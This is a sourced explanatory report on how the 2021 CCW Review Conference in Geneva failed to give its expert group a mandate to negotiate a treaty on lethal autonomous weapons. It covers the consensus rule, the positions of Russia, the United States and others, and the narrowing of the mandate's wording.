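# Hopes for a killer-robot treaty mandate at the 2021 UN weapons conference, and their failure

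## The convention, its consensus rule and the 2021 deadline

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. In December 2021 its member states met in Geneva for their Sixth Review Conference. Many of them, along with the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, hoped the conference would start negotiations on a treaty about weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves. A few states objected, and the conference agreed only to continue discussions.

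An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone is an old and fairly simple example. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles until its sensor detects a radar signal of the right kind, then dives into the radar and explodes. People decide when and where to launch it, but nobody chooses which radar it attacks.

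UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and campaigners say "killer robots". India, Israel and Russia insisted on the word "lethal" in 2021, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Most delegations wanted to drop it because a weapon that does not kill can still break international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Bruun describes a deeper division over whether existing law already covers these weapons clearly enough or whether states need new rules, perhaps binding ones.

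### A framework with optional parts

*Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) recounts how governments failed to agree on rules for inhumane weapons at conferences convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in the 1970s, then reached agreement at a UN conference in 1980. The result is a framework treaty. Its main text covers scope, membership and amendment, while separate protocols restrict particular weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, under Article 4 as printed in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it.

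Rosert's figures from January 2021 show how unevenly states have taken up the convention's parts. The last two rows are for treaties that governments concluded outside the CCW.

| Agreement | Subject | Adopted | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Framework treaty | 1980 | 125 |
| Protocol I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | 1980 | 118 |
| Protocol II | Mines and booby traps | 1980, amended 1996 | 95 |
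| Protocol III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 115 |
| Protocol IV | Blinding lasers | 1995 | 109 |
| Protocol V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 96 |
| Mine Ban Convention | Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | 164 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Cluster munitions | 2008 | 110 |

The parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference to examine the treaty and set its future work. The parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which have all stayed out of both the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. Their membership is the main reason to make rules through the CCW.

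A protocol binds only the states that join it. But because the parties decide by consensus, a state that doesn't want to join a protocol can also stop the others from adopting it.

### Consensus, and whether the parties could vote

In practice the president of a conference puts a draft decision to the room and asks whether any party objects. If none does, the president declares the draft adopted. At the 2006 Review Conference, according to a United Nations summary record, one delegation declined to join the consensus on explosive remnants of war because it found the text inadequate on humanitarian grounds. It did not oppose adoption, so the decision passed. If a party does object, the draft is not adopted. The president can then consult the objectors and return with wording they will tolerate, or leave the passage out. Only parties can object; states outside the treaty, the ICRC and campaign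 groups attend as observers.

Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blames the practice of deciding by consensus for the December 2021 result, since it "allows a single country to block a proposal". A single country can also block procedural decisions. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

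No written rule plainly requires consensus. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) address the subject in one sentence, Rule 34, which requires the conference to "take decisions in accordance with Article 8" of the convention. The rules never use the word "consensus" or specify a voting majority. Article 8 provides for adopting new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention without a vote in 1980, and delegates have mostly taken the phrase to mean consensus.

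The same rules very probably governed the 2021 conference. The United Nations' *Final report of the Preparatory Committee* (2021) recommended the 2016 rules, and the rule numbers cited at the 2016 conference, for vice-presidents, main committees and summary records, match the 2006 text. In January 2021, Rosert also described Rule 34 as referring back to Article 8, with no voting method of its own.

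Rosert considers 1980 a weak precedent. The delegates did not vote that year because they could not agree on how to vote. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research gave a similar account on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011). Opponents of a strict consensus rule allowed the convention to be adopted because states largely agreed on its content, and they reserved their position on later decisions. Rosert adds that the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that a procedure that resulted from a failure to decide sets no rule for the future, so the conference is free to choose another.

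In practice, however, the parties have long worked by consensus. The president of the Second Review Conference stated in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) that they had always "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never voted. This statement describes a habit rather than setting a rule, though such an old habit carries considerable weight in diplomacy. Other forums have clearer rules. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the Conference on Disarmament is explicitly instructed to work by consensus, whereas the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, may vote.

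Caughley accepted that a new protocol needs consensus but doubted that lesser decisions do, such as which of two rival drafts to work from. A mandate, the sentence that fixes what an expert group may do and for how long, looks like a lesser decision too. But getting to a vote would be difficult. If the president ruled that one was in order, any delegation could appeal, and under Rule 20 the appeal goes to the conference "for decision", with no majority specified either. Amending the rules also takes "a decision of the Conference". Rosert treats the change to majority voting as procedural and points to Rule 18, but that rule sets only a quorum, the number of states that must take part, and not the number that must agree. The rules therefore leave room for a vote but don't show how a majority could force one on an unwilling minority.

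*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, an August 2026 briefing by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes a "procedural option" for when consensus fails. One or more states send the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, a written proposal to negotiate a protocol. The Secretary-General asks all parties for their views. If a majority agrees, a negotiating conference follows, open to every state. The United Nations lists 128 parties in 2026, so a majority is 65. In 2021 there were 125 parties, and a majority would have been 63.

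This part of the briefing is correct. Article 8 of the convention requires the agreement of "a majority, that shall not be less than eighteen" parties before the depositary convenes a conference on amendments, and the same threshold applies to proposals for new protocols. A majority could therefore have started negotiations in 2021 over the objections of the rest. But the campaign does not address how such a conference would adopt what it negotiated. The words "in the same manner as this Convention" would still apply, so the dispute about consensus would remain, and objecting states could probably still block adoption.

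### One ban inside the convention, two outside it

The hopes of 2021 rested partly on the convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. According to the United Nations, a group of governmental experts met four times between February 1994 and January 1995 to prepare the First Review Conference. On 13 October 1995 that conference, in Vienna, adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits the use and transfer of these weapons. Twenty-one years later the parties could still welcome the absence of any confirmed use. Campaigners against autonomous weapons saw this as a model for how experts could meet and a Review Conference could then ban a weapon before armies depended on it. *Need more than “slow but steady” when lives are at stake* (Acheson, 2016) notes that the campaign cited the laser protocol as such a model.

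The analogy is imperfect because blinding lasers were a narrow category that armies could give up without losing much. Autonomy is a feature that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, and several leading military powers want it.

The same Vienna conference could not finish its work on landmines, according to a General Assembly resolution in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. The parties continued into 1996 and then adopted a stricter Protocol II, which still allowed anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. Governments that wanted a complete ban worked with non-governmental organisations outside the convention, in what became the Ottawa Process, and had a treaty in 1997. A second group of governments did the same for cluster munitions through the Oslo Process of 2007 and 2008.

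CCW delegates kept working on their own cluster-munitions protocol after that. By October 2011 they had a chair's draft that, according to Caughley, would largely have prohibited munitions more than thirty years old. Some saw merit in it because it might attract producers and users that thought the Oslo treaty went too far. Most states in the Oslo treaty were opposed or indifferent because they expected the protocol to set a lower humanitarian standard. The Review Conference that November ended without a protocol.

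Leaving the CCW thus produced stronger rules, but without the objectors. Rosert thinks this is a serious drawback, because opponents of a ban who stay in a shared forum keep hearing the arguments for it and may gradually change their conduct. That effect fades once the supporters meet among themselves. But staying in the CCW can mean weaker rules. Rosert calls Protocol V, which the parties did agree on in 2003, fairly weak because it makes the countries littered with unexploded munitions responsible for clearing them, rather than the countries that used the weapons.

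### From a discussion to a deadline

The CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when its annual meeting asked the chair to convene informal meetings of experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the chairs reported under their own responsibility, so states did not have to agree to the reports' contents.

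In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference made the talks formal. Decision 1 of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, to meet for ten days in 2017 and "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Acheson counted at least 19 states that already wanted to negotiate a ban, and the campaign called the new group the "bare minimum" for credible progress. The decision planned a session in April if funding allowed, or in August if not, but the group met for only five days, in November.

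The campaign's complaint was about the kind of mandate. CCW diplomats fight over single verbs because each verb allows a different result:

| Verb | What the group may do | What it can hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss | Exchange views and hear experts | A report, perhaps only the chair's |
| Elaborate | Work out possible measures in writing | Draft content, with its legal form still open |
| Negotiate | Bargain over the text of an agreement | A draft agreement for states to adopt or reject |

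A government can take part in discussions for years without conceding that a new rule is needed. It can even help "elaborate" measures while maintaining that they should become a voluntary code. Agreeing to "negotiate" a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties, concedes most of that argument at the start. A state that fears the final treaty therefore has good reason to object to the word "negotiate" years before anyone drafts an article, and the consensus rule lets it block that word. In December 2021 the parties settled on "elaborate". A mandate to negotiate would not have guaranteed a protocol, since any party could still have objected to the finished text.

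The GGE reached some agreement within its weaker mandate. It drew up a set of guiding principles in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, when the annual meeting endorsed all eleven. Under them, international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and humans, not machines, remain responsible for their use. The principles create no new legal duties, and they left open how much human involvement the law requires and what should come next. In both 2018 and 2019 the group considered four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on human-machine interaction and existing law, or no further legal measures.

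In 2019 the parties also extended the group's work through 2020 and 2021 and expected a report in time for the Sixth Review Conference. They widened its task to clarifying, and possibly developing, the "normative and operational framework", meaning the rules and practices that should apply. The group lost much of that time to the pandemic. The 2020 annual meeting could not take place, and the group closed its 2020 work only in April 2021, without an agreed substantive report. That same month the parties set the conference for 13 to 17 December by a silence procedure, in which a written proposal passes unless someone objects.

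The December 2021 deadline was political rather than legal. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* points out that any party may propose a new protocol at any time. Annual meetings had set the mandates of 2013 and 2019, and the parties had adopted Protocol V between two Review Conferences. But the group's mandate was running out, the conference had additional protocols on its agenda, and the next Review Conference would not come for about five years. Delegations therefore treated the date as a deadline. The GGE met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, and finished on 8 December, five days before the conference opened.

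## What states, campaigners and analysts expected before the conference

In 2021 campaigners demanded a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and some still hoped for one in the week the conference opened, but almost nobody forecast it. Human Rights Watch (2021), which strongly supported a mandate, called that result "unlikely" in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, a report it published with a Harvard Law School clinic on 1 December.

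### How many states wanted a treaty

Campaigners regularly said that most states wanted a legally binding instrument. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said so on Democracy Now! (2021) on 6 December, when the news programme's presenter cited a Washington Post figure of at least 30 countries in favour of a ban. Other counts were higher because they covered more than bans. Just after the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) named 40 countries that had called for new international law to "ban and restrict" the weapons, though it listed China only for restrictions on their use. *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern*, published by UNA-UK, the British United Nations Association and a member of the campaign, counted 66 countries plus New Zealand, which had declared its support on 30 November. The campaign itself counted 68 in a press release on 17 December,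 which UNA-UK reposted as *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges*.

Those 68 states had called for "a legal instrument", meaning a binding agreement, though some of them may have wanted much less than a complete ban. The campaign did not say how many were parties to the CCW or how many wanted to negotiate inside it. If all 68 were parties, they made up 54% of the convention's 125 parties.

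Human Rights Watch named 40 countries, well short of half, but added that dozens more had endorsed new law through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries. Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* similarly treats a statement by the Movement as representing most countries in the CCW. But India belongs to the Movement and opposed a treaty, so a bloc's statement is weaker evidence of a country's position than a statement from its own government. A majority probably favoured binding rules in 2021, though many of those countries had said so only through a group.

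Most supporters favoured a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they differed on which to prohibit. A group of ten states that included Argentina, the Philippines and Palestine wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, any autonomous weapon aimed at people, and systems that were not predictable or explainable enough. Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted the prohibitions to include weapons that made it impossible to hold anyone responsible for an attack.

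On 12 May 2021, the ICRC called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those used against people, with strict limits on all others to keep them under human control. One proposed limit would have allowed their use only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that such limits were legally feasible, according to Bruun.

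Supporters wanted a treaty largely because they thought a machine could not make certain judgements. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, but recognising this can depend on gestures and local custom. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage also takes judgement, and the right answer may change minutes after a weapon is launched. Supporters also worried that nobody would be criminally responsible for an attack that no commander could have predicted. Austria argued that because governments disagreed about what existing law required, they should write it down.

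### What the opponents wanted instead

The United States preferred voluntary rules. On 2 December the US official Josh Dorosin told the GGE that the best way forward was a "non-binding code of conduct", according to an Agence France-Presse story carried by NDTV. He said the code would promote responsible behaviour and help states comply with international law. US delegates also argued during the year that autonomous weapons might be more accurate, so handing some tasks to machines could improve compliance with the law.

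Goose objected that adopting a code of conduct meant accepting that armies would acquire the weapons and regulating only their use. He thought the United States was protecting its ability to build them. This is an opponent's reading of US motives, but it is compatible with the US position, because a government that expects a weapon to be useful and lawful has little reason to accept a ban on developing it.

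Britain was also wary of regulating early. Bruun lists it among the states that pointed to the weapons' possible military and humanitarian benefits and thought it enough to clarify existing law and add some positive obligations, meaning things states must do when using the weapons. The British delegation also took up Portugal's idea for a compendium of the existing rules that apply, which Portugal said would not rule out a later treaty. The Philippines called the compendium a "distraction", and Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done the work.

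Russia considered existing international humanitarian law sufficient and opposed any new norms, although it would accept a manual or compendium. India also considered existing law sufficient. It objected in particular to international standards for weapon reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful, because it regarded such reviews as a national matter.

The reasons were also strategic. Keaten (2021) reported for the Associated Press during the conference that some powers feared their enemies or armed groups might develop the weapons while they themselves could not. Some governments also saw little difference between autonomous weapons and the computer-aided targeting they already used.

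The United States wanted a new voluntary code, while Russia did not want new norms of any kind. Both refused to start negotiating binding norms, which was enough to block a mandate under the consensus rule.

### The expert group's year

The GGE started late because Russia objected to holding meetings under pandemic conditions, and the dispute held up the convention's work until April 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a Russian paper of 13 April on the status of the previous year's meetings. The same organisation's calendar, *2021 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, then lists an informal exchange from 28 June to 5 July. UNODA dates the three formal sessions to 3–13 August (nine working days), 24 September–1 October (six) and 2–8 December (five), all in the four and a half months before the conference.

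The chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, wanted to turn several years of discussion into recommendations. His paper drew on a French and German proposal to separate "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons. States would prohibit fully autonomous weapons as inherently unlawful and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could sort weapons by level of autonomy. As the year went on, more of them favoured looking at how armed forces use weapons, and prohibiting those that could not be used in line with international humanitarian law.

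Views did converge on this point, but it was the easiest one, because existing law already rules out a weapon that no one can use lawfully. The group did not agree on either of the harder proposals, which were to prohibit weapons without "meaningful human control" and to prohibit weapons that target people. It could not even agree to use the word "control", which most delegations wanted and Canada, Israel and the United States opposed.

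Pecsteen circulated a draft report on 22 November. It recommended that the conference adopt a political declaration recording what the group had achieved and give a new group a mandate for 2022 to "negotiate an instrument", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). Campaigners wanted the word "negotiate", but an "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary text, and Pecsteen openly asked delegations to accept some "constructive ambiguity".

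Several delegations wanted the proposed mandate to specify a legally binding instrument, while the United States worried that the word "instrument" already suggested a binding agreement. India, Turkey and the United States thought the declaration was premature, but Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted a more ambitious one. Russia rejected the whole plan and asked the parties to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. Some states argued that the group had no authority to recommend negotiations. Human Rights Watch answered that the group's task included the "development" of a framework, which would cover negotiating one.

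Both recommendations were still in the draft on 4 December, when *Good faith and ambition need apply* (Acheson, 2021) called the one on negotiations "critical". Pecsteen issued revised drafts on 6 and 7 December and a final one on 8 December, by which time the substance was gone. The group agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had reached no consensus on its conclusions, and it recommended no mandate. Pecsteen published the rest as a chairperson's summary, which did not commit anyone else.

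### Who blocked the report

The accounts disagree about who was responsible. The campaign gave its list the next day. Human Rights Watch gave a slightly different one at the opening of the conference, in its *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* (2021). SIPRI researchers Bruun and Boulanin wrote about it later, Bruun in the 2022 yearbook and Boulanin (2023) in the next edition's chapter on the same subject.

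| Account | States it holds mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, 9 December 2021 | United States, United Kingdom, India, Russia |
| Human Rights Watch, 13 December 2021 | Russia, India, Israel, United States |
| Bruun, 2022 | Russia in particular, in the view of many delegations |
| Boulanin, 2023 | Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular" |

Cuba's objections are surprising because Human Rights Watch counted it among the 40 countries that supported new law. Boulanin does not explain the objections, but a government can want a treaty and still reject a particular draft. Campaigners who sorted states by their attitude to a treaty would have had no reason to list Cuba as an opponent.

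The same difference probably explains why the United States is prominent in the campaigners' lists and absent from Boulanin's. It opposed a binding instrument and disliked parts of the draft, but it was also promoting its own agreement. Russia opposed both the plan for a mandate and most of the text. The SIPRI accounts are the better guide to who stripped the report of its content, since they follow the bargaining over the draft, and they suggest that Russia was the most responsible. India played a substantial part by either account. The case against Britain is weaker, because Bruun records its doubts about regulation but does not name it among the states that resisted the declaration.

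### Demands and hopes before the opening

The experts made no recommendation, so the conference had to decide on a mandate. Campaigners repeated their demands. Acheson had written on 4 December that the parties "must seize this opportunity" and adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch made the same demand in its December report and added that, if the conference refused, supporters should commit to negotiating elsewhere as soon as possible.

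The campaign was more hopeful in its statement of 9 December. It said that states "still have a chance" and that public expectations "remain high" that they would take it, but cited no poll. One measure of public interest is the petition that Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International gave the conference president on 13 December. It had just over 17,000 signatures (Acheson, 2021, *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*), which is modest for a worldwide appeal.

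UNA-UK came closest to predicting success. "We remain optimistic that states will grasp this opportunity," it wrote in the week of the conference, though in the same sentence it noted "warning signs" from the experts' meeting. It also told supporters that if the conference failed, a separate process should follow, like those that had produced the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. UNA-UK was lobbying its own government at the time and had good reason to sound hopeful, so its stated optimism is weak evidence of what its staff expected.

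Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots used the phrase "historic opportunity" on 2 and 13 December to describe what states could do, but she did not say that they would do it. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, later used the phrase to describe how the event had been billed.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had joined the call for a ban in November 2018, but his message on the conference's opening day asked for less than the campaign did. He encouraged the conference to agree on "an ambitious plan for the future" to restrict the use of certain types of autonomous weapons. *U.N. chief urges action on 'killer robots' as Geneva talks open* (Farge, 2021), a Reuters report, described this as a call for new rules. The message as quoted did not specify a treaty or a date for negotiations.

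Many delegations had also aimed for less than a treaty mandate. According to Boulanin, they wanted a new and meaningful political commitment on regulation, which would show that the CCW was more than a forum for discussion. Pecsteen's declaration might have met that standard, so its loss on 8 December disappointed governments that had never expected to start treaty negotiations that month.

### What people actually forecast

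Some of the most vivid predictions were about the weapons rather than the diplomacy. JURIST's *Time Is Running Out to Stop Killer Robots* (2021) warned that widespread use "could be just around the corner" unless states urgently agreed a treaty. In the BBC's Reith Lectures, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined small lethal weapons costing five to ten dollars each, so that the price of one F-35 fighter would buy 20 million of them. Both warnings were conditional, and neither included an estimate of how likely the conference was to act.

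Doubts about the CCW went back at least three years before the conference. In November 2018, after Russia succeeded in cutting the following year's talks from ten days to seven, the campaign's Mary Wareham told the Future of Life Institute (2018) that it seemed "ever more likely" that states would look for other routes to a treaty, though she gave no date.

In December 2021, Human Rights Watch explained why it was pessimistic about a new protocol. The experts would have to recommend a negotiating mandate, the conference would have to adopt one, and the parties would then have to negotiate and adopt the text. The conference could adopt a mandate without the experts' recommendation, but each step needed consensus, and some states firmly opposed all three. Those states had stated their objections publicly for months.

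On the opening day, Reuters reported, in the version carried by Gadgets 360, that diplomats also considered an agreement to launch a treaty unlikely and expected Russia, among others, to oppose it. One diplomat said there was "not enough support to launch a treaty at this stage" but thought states could agree on some principles to apply nationally. *A UN convention on lethal autonomous weapons systems is not in sight*, a German commentary published that day, quoted Marius Pletsch, a German campaigner. He thought a treaty made in another forum would not include the military powers but could still influence them in the long term.

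Forecasting platforms provide little evidence of what people expected before the conference. *Will the United States sign a Treaty*, a question by crule on Metaculus, where users estimate the probability of future events, asked whether Washington would join a treaty prohibiting these weapons before 2031. It opened on 25 November 2021, less than three weeks before the conference. The community's estimate was 11% in December 2024, from 46 forecasters, and 5% in October 2025, from 48. Both estimates date from years after the conference, and they concern a US signature, which other states would not need to begin negotiations.

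Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and civilian harm, made the most specific forecast. In *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations*, Moyes (2021) wrote on 13 December that the conference would probably give the GGE a new mandate to continue its conversation, with "no real ambition for the future". He expected governments to accept this because, although most would have rejected such a mandate in the GGE, the group's failure allowed the conference president to present it as a rescue. The same day, Human Rights Watch warned the parties against merely renewing the old mandate with no more than two weeks of talks the following year.

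Moyes still thought the conference could be useful. He advised supporters to stop complaining about procedure and jointly call for negotiations there, because a large enough group of states could later build on that record. He considered this more important than the mandate, which he expected a few heavily armed states to control.

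## The conference of December 2021 and why it gave no mandate to negotiate

The Sixth Review Conference opened on Monday 13 December 2021 at the Palais des Nations in Geneva, with the French ambassador Yann Hwang as president. By Thursday the delegations had a draft mandate that did not mention negotiations. Nearly all who spoke about the draft that day regretted how weak it was, but none of them blocked it, and the delegations adopted it on Friday.

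### From the opening speeches to Friday's decision

On Monday the delegates heard Guterres's message, and Pecsteen presented the expert group's nearly empty report. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists Russia as the first state to respond to the report. Almost fifty statements followed that day in the general exchange of views, and more on Tuesday.

Many of the speakers still asked for a treaty. Sri Lanka (2021) wanted the GGE to have a negotiating mandate and work towards a new protocol prohibiting weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention. According to Acheson, New Zealand argued that the CCW could not be a forum that starts discussions on the most pressing weapons but cannot conclude them. In a recorded message, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, ICRC president Maurer (2021) repeated the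 organisation's call for binding limits.

The conference then split its work between two committees. Main Committee I went through the draft final declaration and the existing protocols, while Main Committee II dealt with autonomous weapons. *Bracketing human suffering and gender diversity* (Acheson, 2021) reports that Main Committee I left the declaration's section on autonomous weapons to be filled in later. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists three drafts of Main Committee II's report, dated 14, 16 and 17 December.

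Delegations did most of the bargaining over the mandate in informal consultations and behind closed doors. On Thursday afternoon the committee met to discuss the resulting compromise, which *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) printed in full. This and Acheson's other daily reports are the most detailed public account of the week, but Acheson directs Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and strongly supported a treaty.

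On Friday the delegations still had to agree how many days the GGE would meet in 2022. Most preferred 15 or 20, according to Bruun, but Russia insisted on a maximum of ten. *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, by Acheson, recounts that the United States asked for two more and gave its reasons, which Russia dismissed as "artificial". Spain said that if every delegation but one could accept more days, consensus should mean going with the rest. Russia answered objections throughout the day with "our position has not changed", and the conference settled on ten days.

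Acheson writes that everyone else in the discussion wanted more than ten days, but also that Cuba supported Russia on this point. Cuba's support did not change the result.

### How the wording changed

The most important changes came before Thursday, when the verb "negotiate" and the noun "instrument" both disappeared.

| Text | What the GGE was to do |
|---|---|
| 2019 mandate, which Russia wanted to renew | Clarify, and possibly develop, the "normative and operational framework" |
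| Pecsteen's draft, November 2021 | "Negotiate an instrument" on regulating the weapons |
| Main Committee II, 16 December 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| Decision of the conference | The same task as on 16 December, in ten days of meetings |

The central sentence changed very little after Thursday. Under that day's draft, the GGE was to build on recommendations and conclusions "contained in the reports of" the group. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes the decision with only "of". The longer phrase still appeared in a draft of the final document dated 10 January 2022, which Bruun quotes, so the cut was probably editorial and not something a delegation won on Friday. It may have had a small effect, because Pecsteen's summary was an annex to the group's report. A delegation could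 have argued that the longer wording included the summary's conclusions, while the shorter wording covers only the group's own.

Boulanin considers the result mainly a renewal of the previous mandate with minor adjustments. That put it much closer to what Russia had requested than to what Pecsteen had proposed.

### What the mandate allowed and what it left out

The instruction to "consider proposals" let governments submit anything, including treaty text. Eleven states did so in 2022 with a paper called "Draft Protocol VI", and the group's report for that year lists binding instruments among the options it discussed. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) cites unnamed experts who thought the mandate provided no basis for substantive work on a binding measure. The group could in fact discuss such a measure in detail, though the experts were right that it could not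 negotiate one.

The word "elaborate" allowed the group to put measures in writing but left their legal form open. But the measures were only "possible", and the 2022 report lists the option that no further legal measures are needed.

The words "by consensus" apply to elaborating measures, and a later sentence requires consensus again for the group's report. The group already worked by consensus, but the repetition gave an objector wording to cite while the group was still drafting.

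Supporters of a treaty gained most from the reference to "the example of existing protocols", since those protocols are binding. But the group only had to take this example "into account", and the same sentence also included "other options", so a state that wanted a code of conduct could rely on it too.

The group was also to bring in "legal, military, and technological" expertise. That list omits ethics, although a separate sentence says that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the work. The omission mattered because many supporters of a treaty objected to machines killing people even where the attack would be lawful.

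The GGE's ten days of meetings, scheduled for March and July 2022, were half of what it had in 2021. The group had to report to the next annual meeting but had no target date for an agreement. The mandate did not mention prohibitions, human control or a legally binding instrument. The word "instrument" did not appear in the group's mandate until November 2023, when the parties told it to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

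### Reactions in Geneva

Austria was among the most critical delegations on Thursday. It warned that the mandate's breadth would lead to protracted discussion, though some had argued that a broad mandate was needed to accommodate different views. Austria was not convinced by the "logic of something being better than nothing" on such an urgent issue.

Palestine, Panama and Sierra Leone also expressed profound disappointment. Palestine argued that postponement was not neutral because developers could keep working in the meantime without prohibitions or regulations. Palestine and Sierra Leone expected armed forces to test and use the weapons mostly in the global south. Panama said governments could prove the CCW was the right forum only by showing genuine political will, not by using it for geopolitical tactics or to keep up appearances.

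The United States replied that disappointment was not the same as failure, and that a lack of consensus did not mean multilateralism was eroding. It called recognising differences and continuing to work towards consensus "the essence of multilateralism". Acheson objected that the United States, Russia and a few others repeatedly got their way by wearing down the other delegations.

The American point is fair as a general description of diplomacy, since governments often need years to agree, but it doesn't refute Palestine's. Talks that continue without a result favor the states that want no new rules over those that do want them, because no rules are adopted in the meantime.

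On Friday, Switzerland (2021) read a joint statement for 16 states, including Germany, Italy, Brazil and South Africa. They said the mandate "should have been clearer and more ambitious", and that states should invoke consensus only "responsibly and seldom" to protect their positions. They still welcomed the continuation of the group's work. Austria concluded that the CCW "does not emerge stronger" from the conference. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said that decisions should not be subject to a veto, and according to Klare they explicitly raised the possibility of working elsewhere.

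The campaign group Stop Killer Robots was harsher, calling the mandate "ambiguous" and a disgraceful reflection of the year's work. Its staff already regarded a process outside the CCW as the only way to make progress.

### Who blocked what

Several accounts name the states that prevented a treaty mandate, but their evidence varies in kind. States raised some of the objections in open meetings, while organisations that wanted a treaty attributed others to them.

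| Proposal | States held responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten days of GGE meetings | Russia, supported by Cuba | Open objections on Friday, reported by Acheson |
| Informal consultations on incendiary weapons | Russia and Cuba | Open opposition, reported by Acheson and Human Rights Watch |
| Mandate to negotiate binding rules | Russia, United States, India and Israel | Attribution by Human Rights Watch |
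| Mandate to negotiate binding rules | A minority "including the US and Russia" | Attribution by Stop Killer Robots |

Human Rights Watch named four states as "primarily responsible" and mentioned a handful of others without naming them. Because delegations worked out the compromise in private, the public accounts do not show who rejected which words that week. The attributions are still plausible, since Russia had opposed any new norms in the GGE only days earlier and the United States had argued there for a voluntary code. At the conference, the United States proposed spending two years on that code, but the idea received little support.

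Russia's opposition would have stopped a negotiating mandate even if the other three had given way. The longer lists help identify who opposed negotiations, but they don't show that each state's opposition was needed to block a mandate. Klare attributes the code of conduct to Russia as well as the United States, although Russia did not want one.

### How far the consensus rule explains the result

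Campaigners mostly blamed the consensus rule, and Friday's dispute over meeting days supports their view. A large majority wanted more time, but Russia refused, and the majority had to accept Russia's number of days. Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion about the incendiary weapons debate, in which twenty countries had asked for dedicated discussions.

But the consensus rule does not explain why states use their power to block. The parties adopted the laser protocol in 1995 under the same practice. The majority also did not use every means it had, such as proposing a negotiating conference in writing under Article 8. Acheson, who was very critical of Russia, conceded that states had never made a concerted effort to challenge the misuse of consensus.

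### Military interests and sincere disagreement

According to Klare, Russia and the United States were opposed because they had ambitious plans to add autonomous weapons to their arsenals and did not want to accept limits. Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK similarly said that the few powerful states developing the weapons were the ones blocking new rules. The states developing the weapons and those opposing new rules did overlap, and a government that is paying for a weapon has an obvious reason to avoid a ban on it. But this motive is an inference from what those governments were building, and none of them gave it as a reason in the public debates.

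It also fits some countries better than others. France is a major military power, yet it and Germany had proposed that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Cuba is not a leading developer, and earlier in the week it had warned that inaction would repeat the history of nuclear weapons, which states built first and have still not managed to abolish. Yet Cuba then backed Russia on the ten days.

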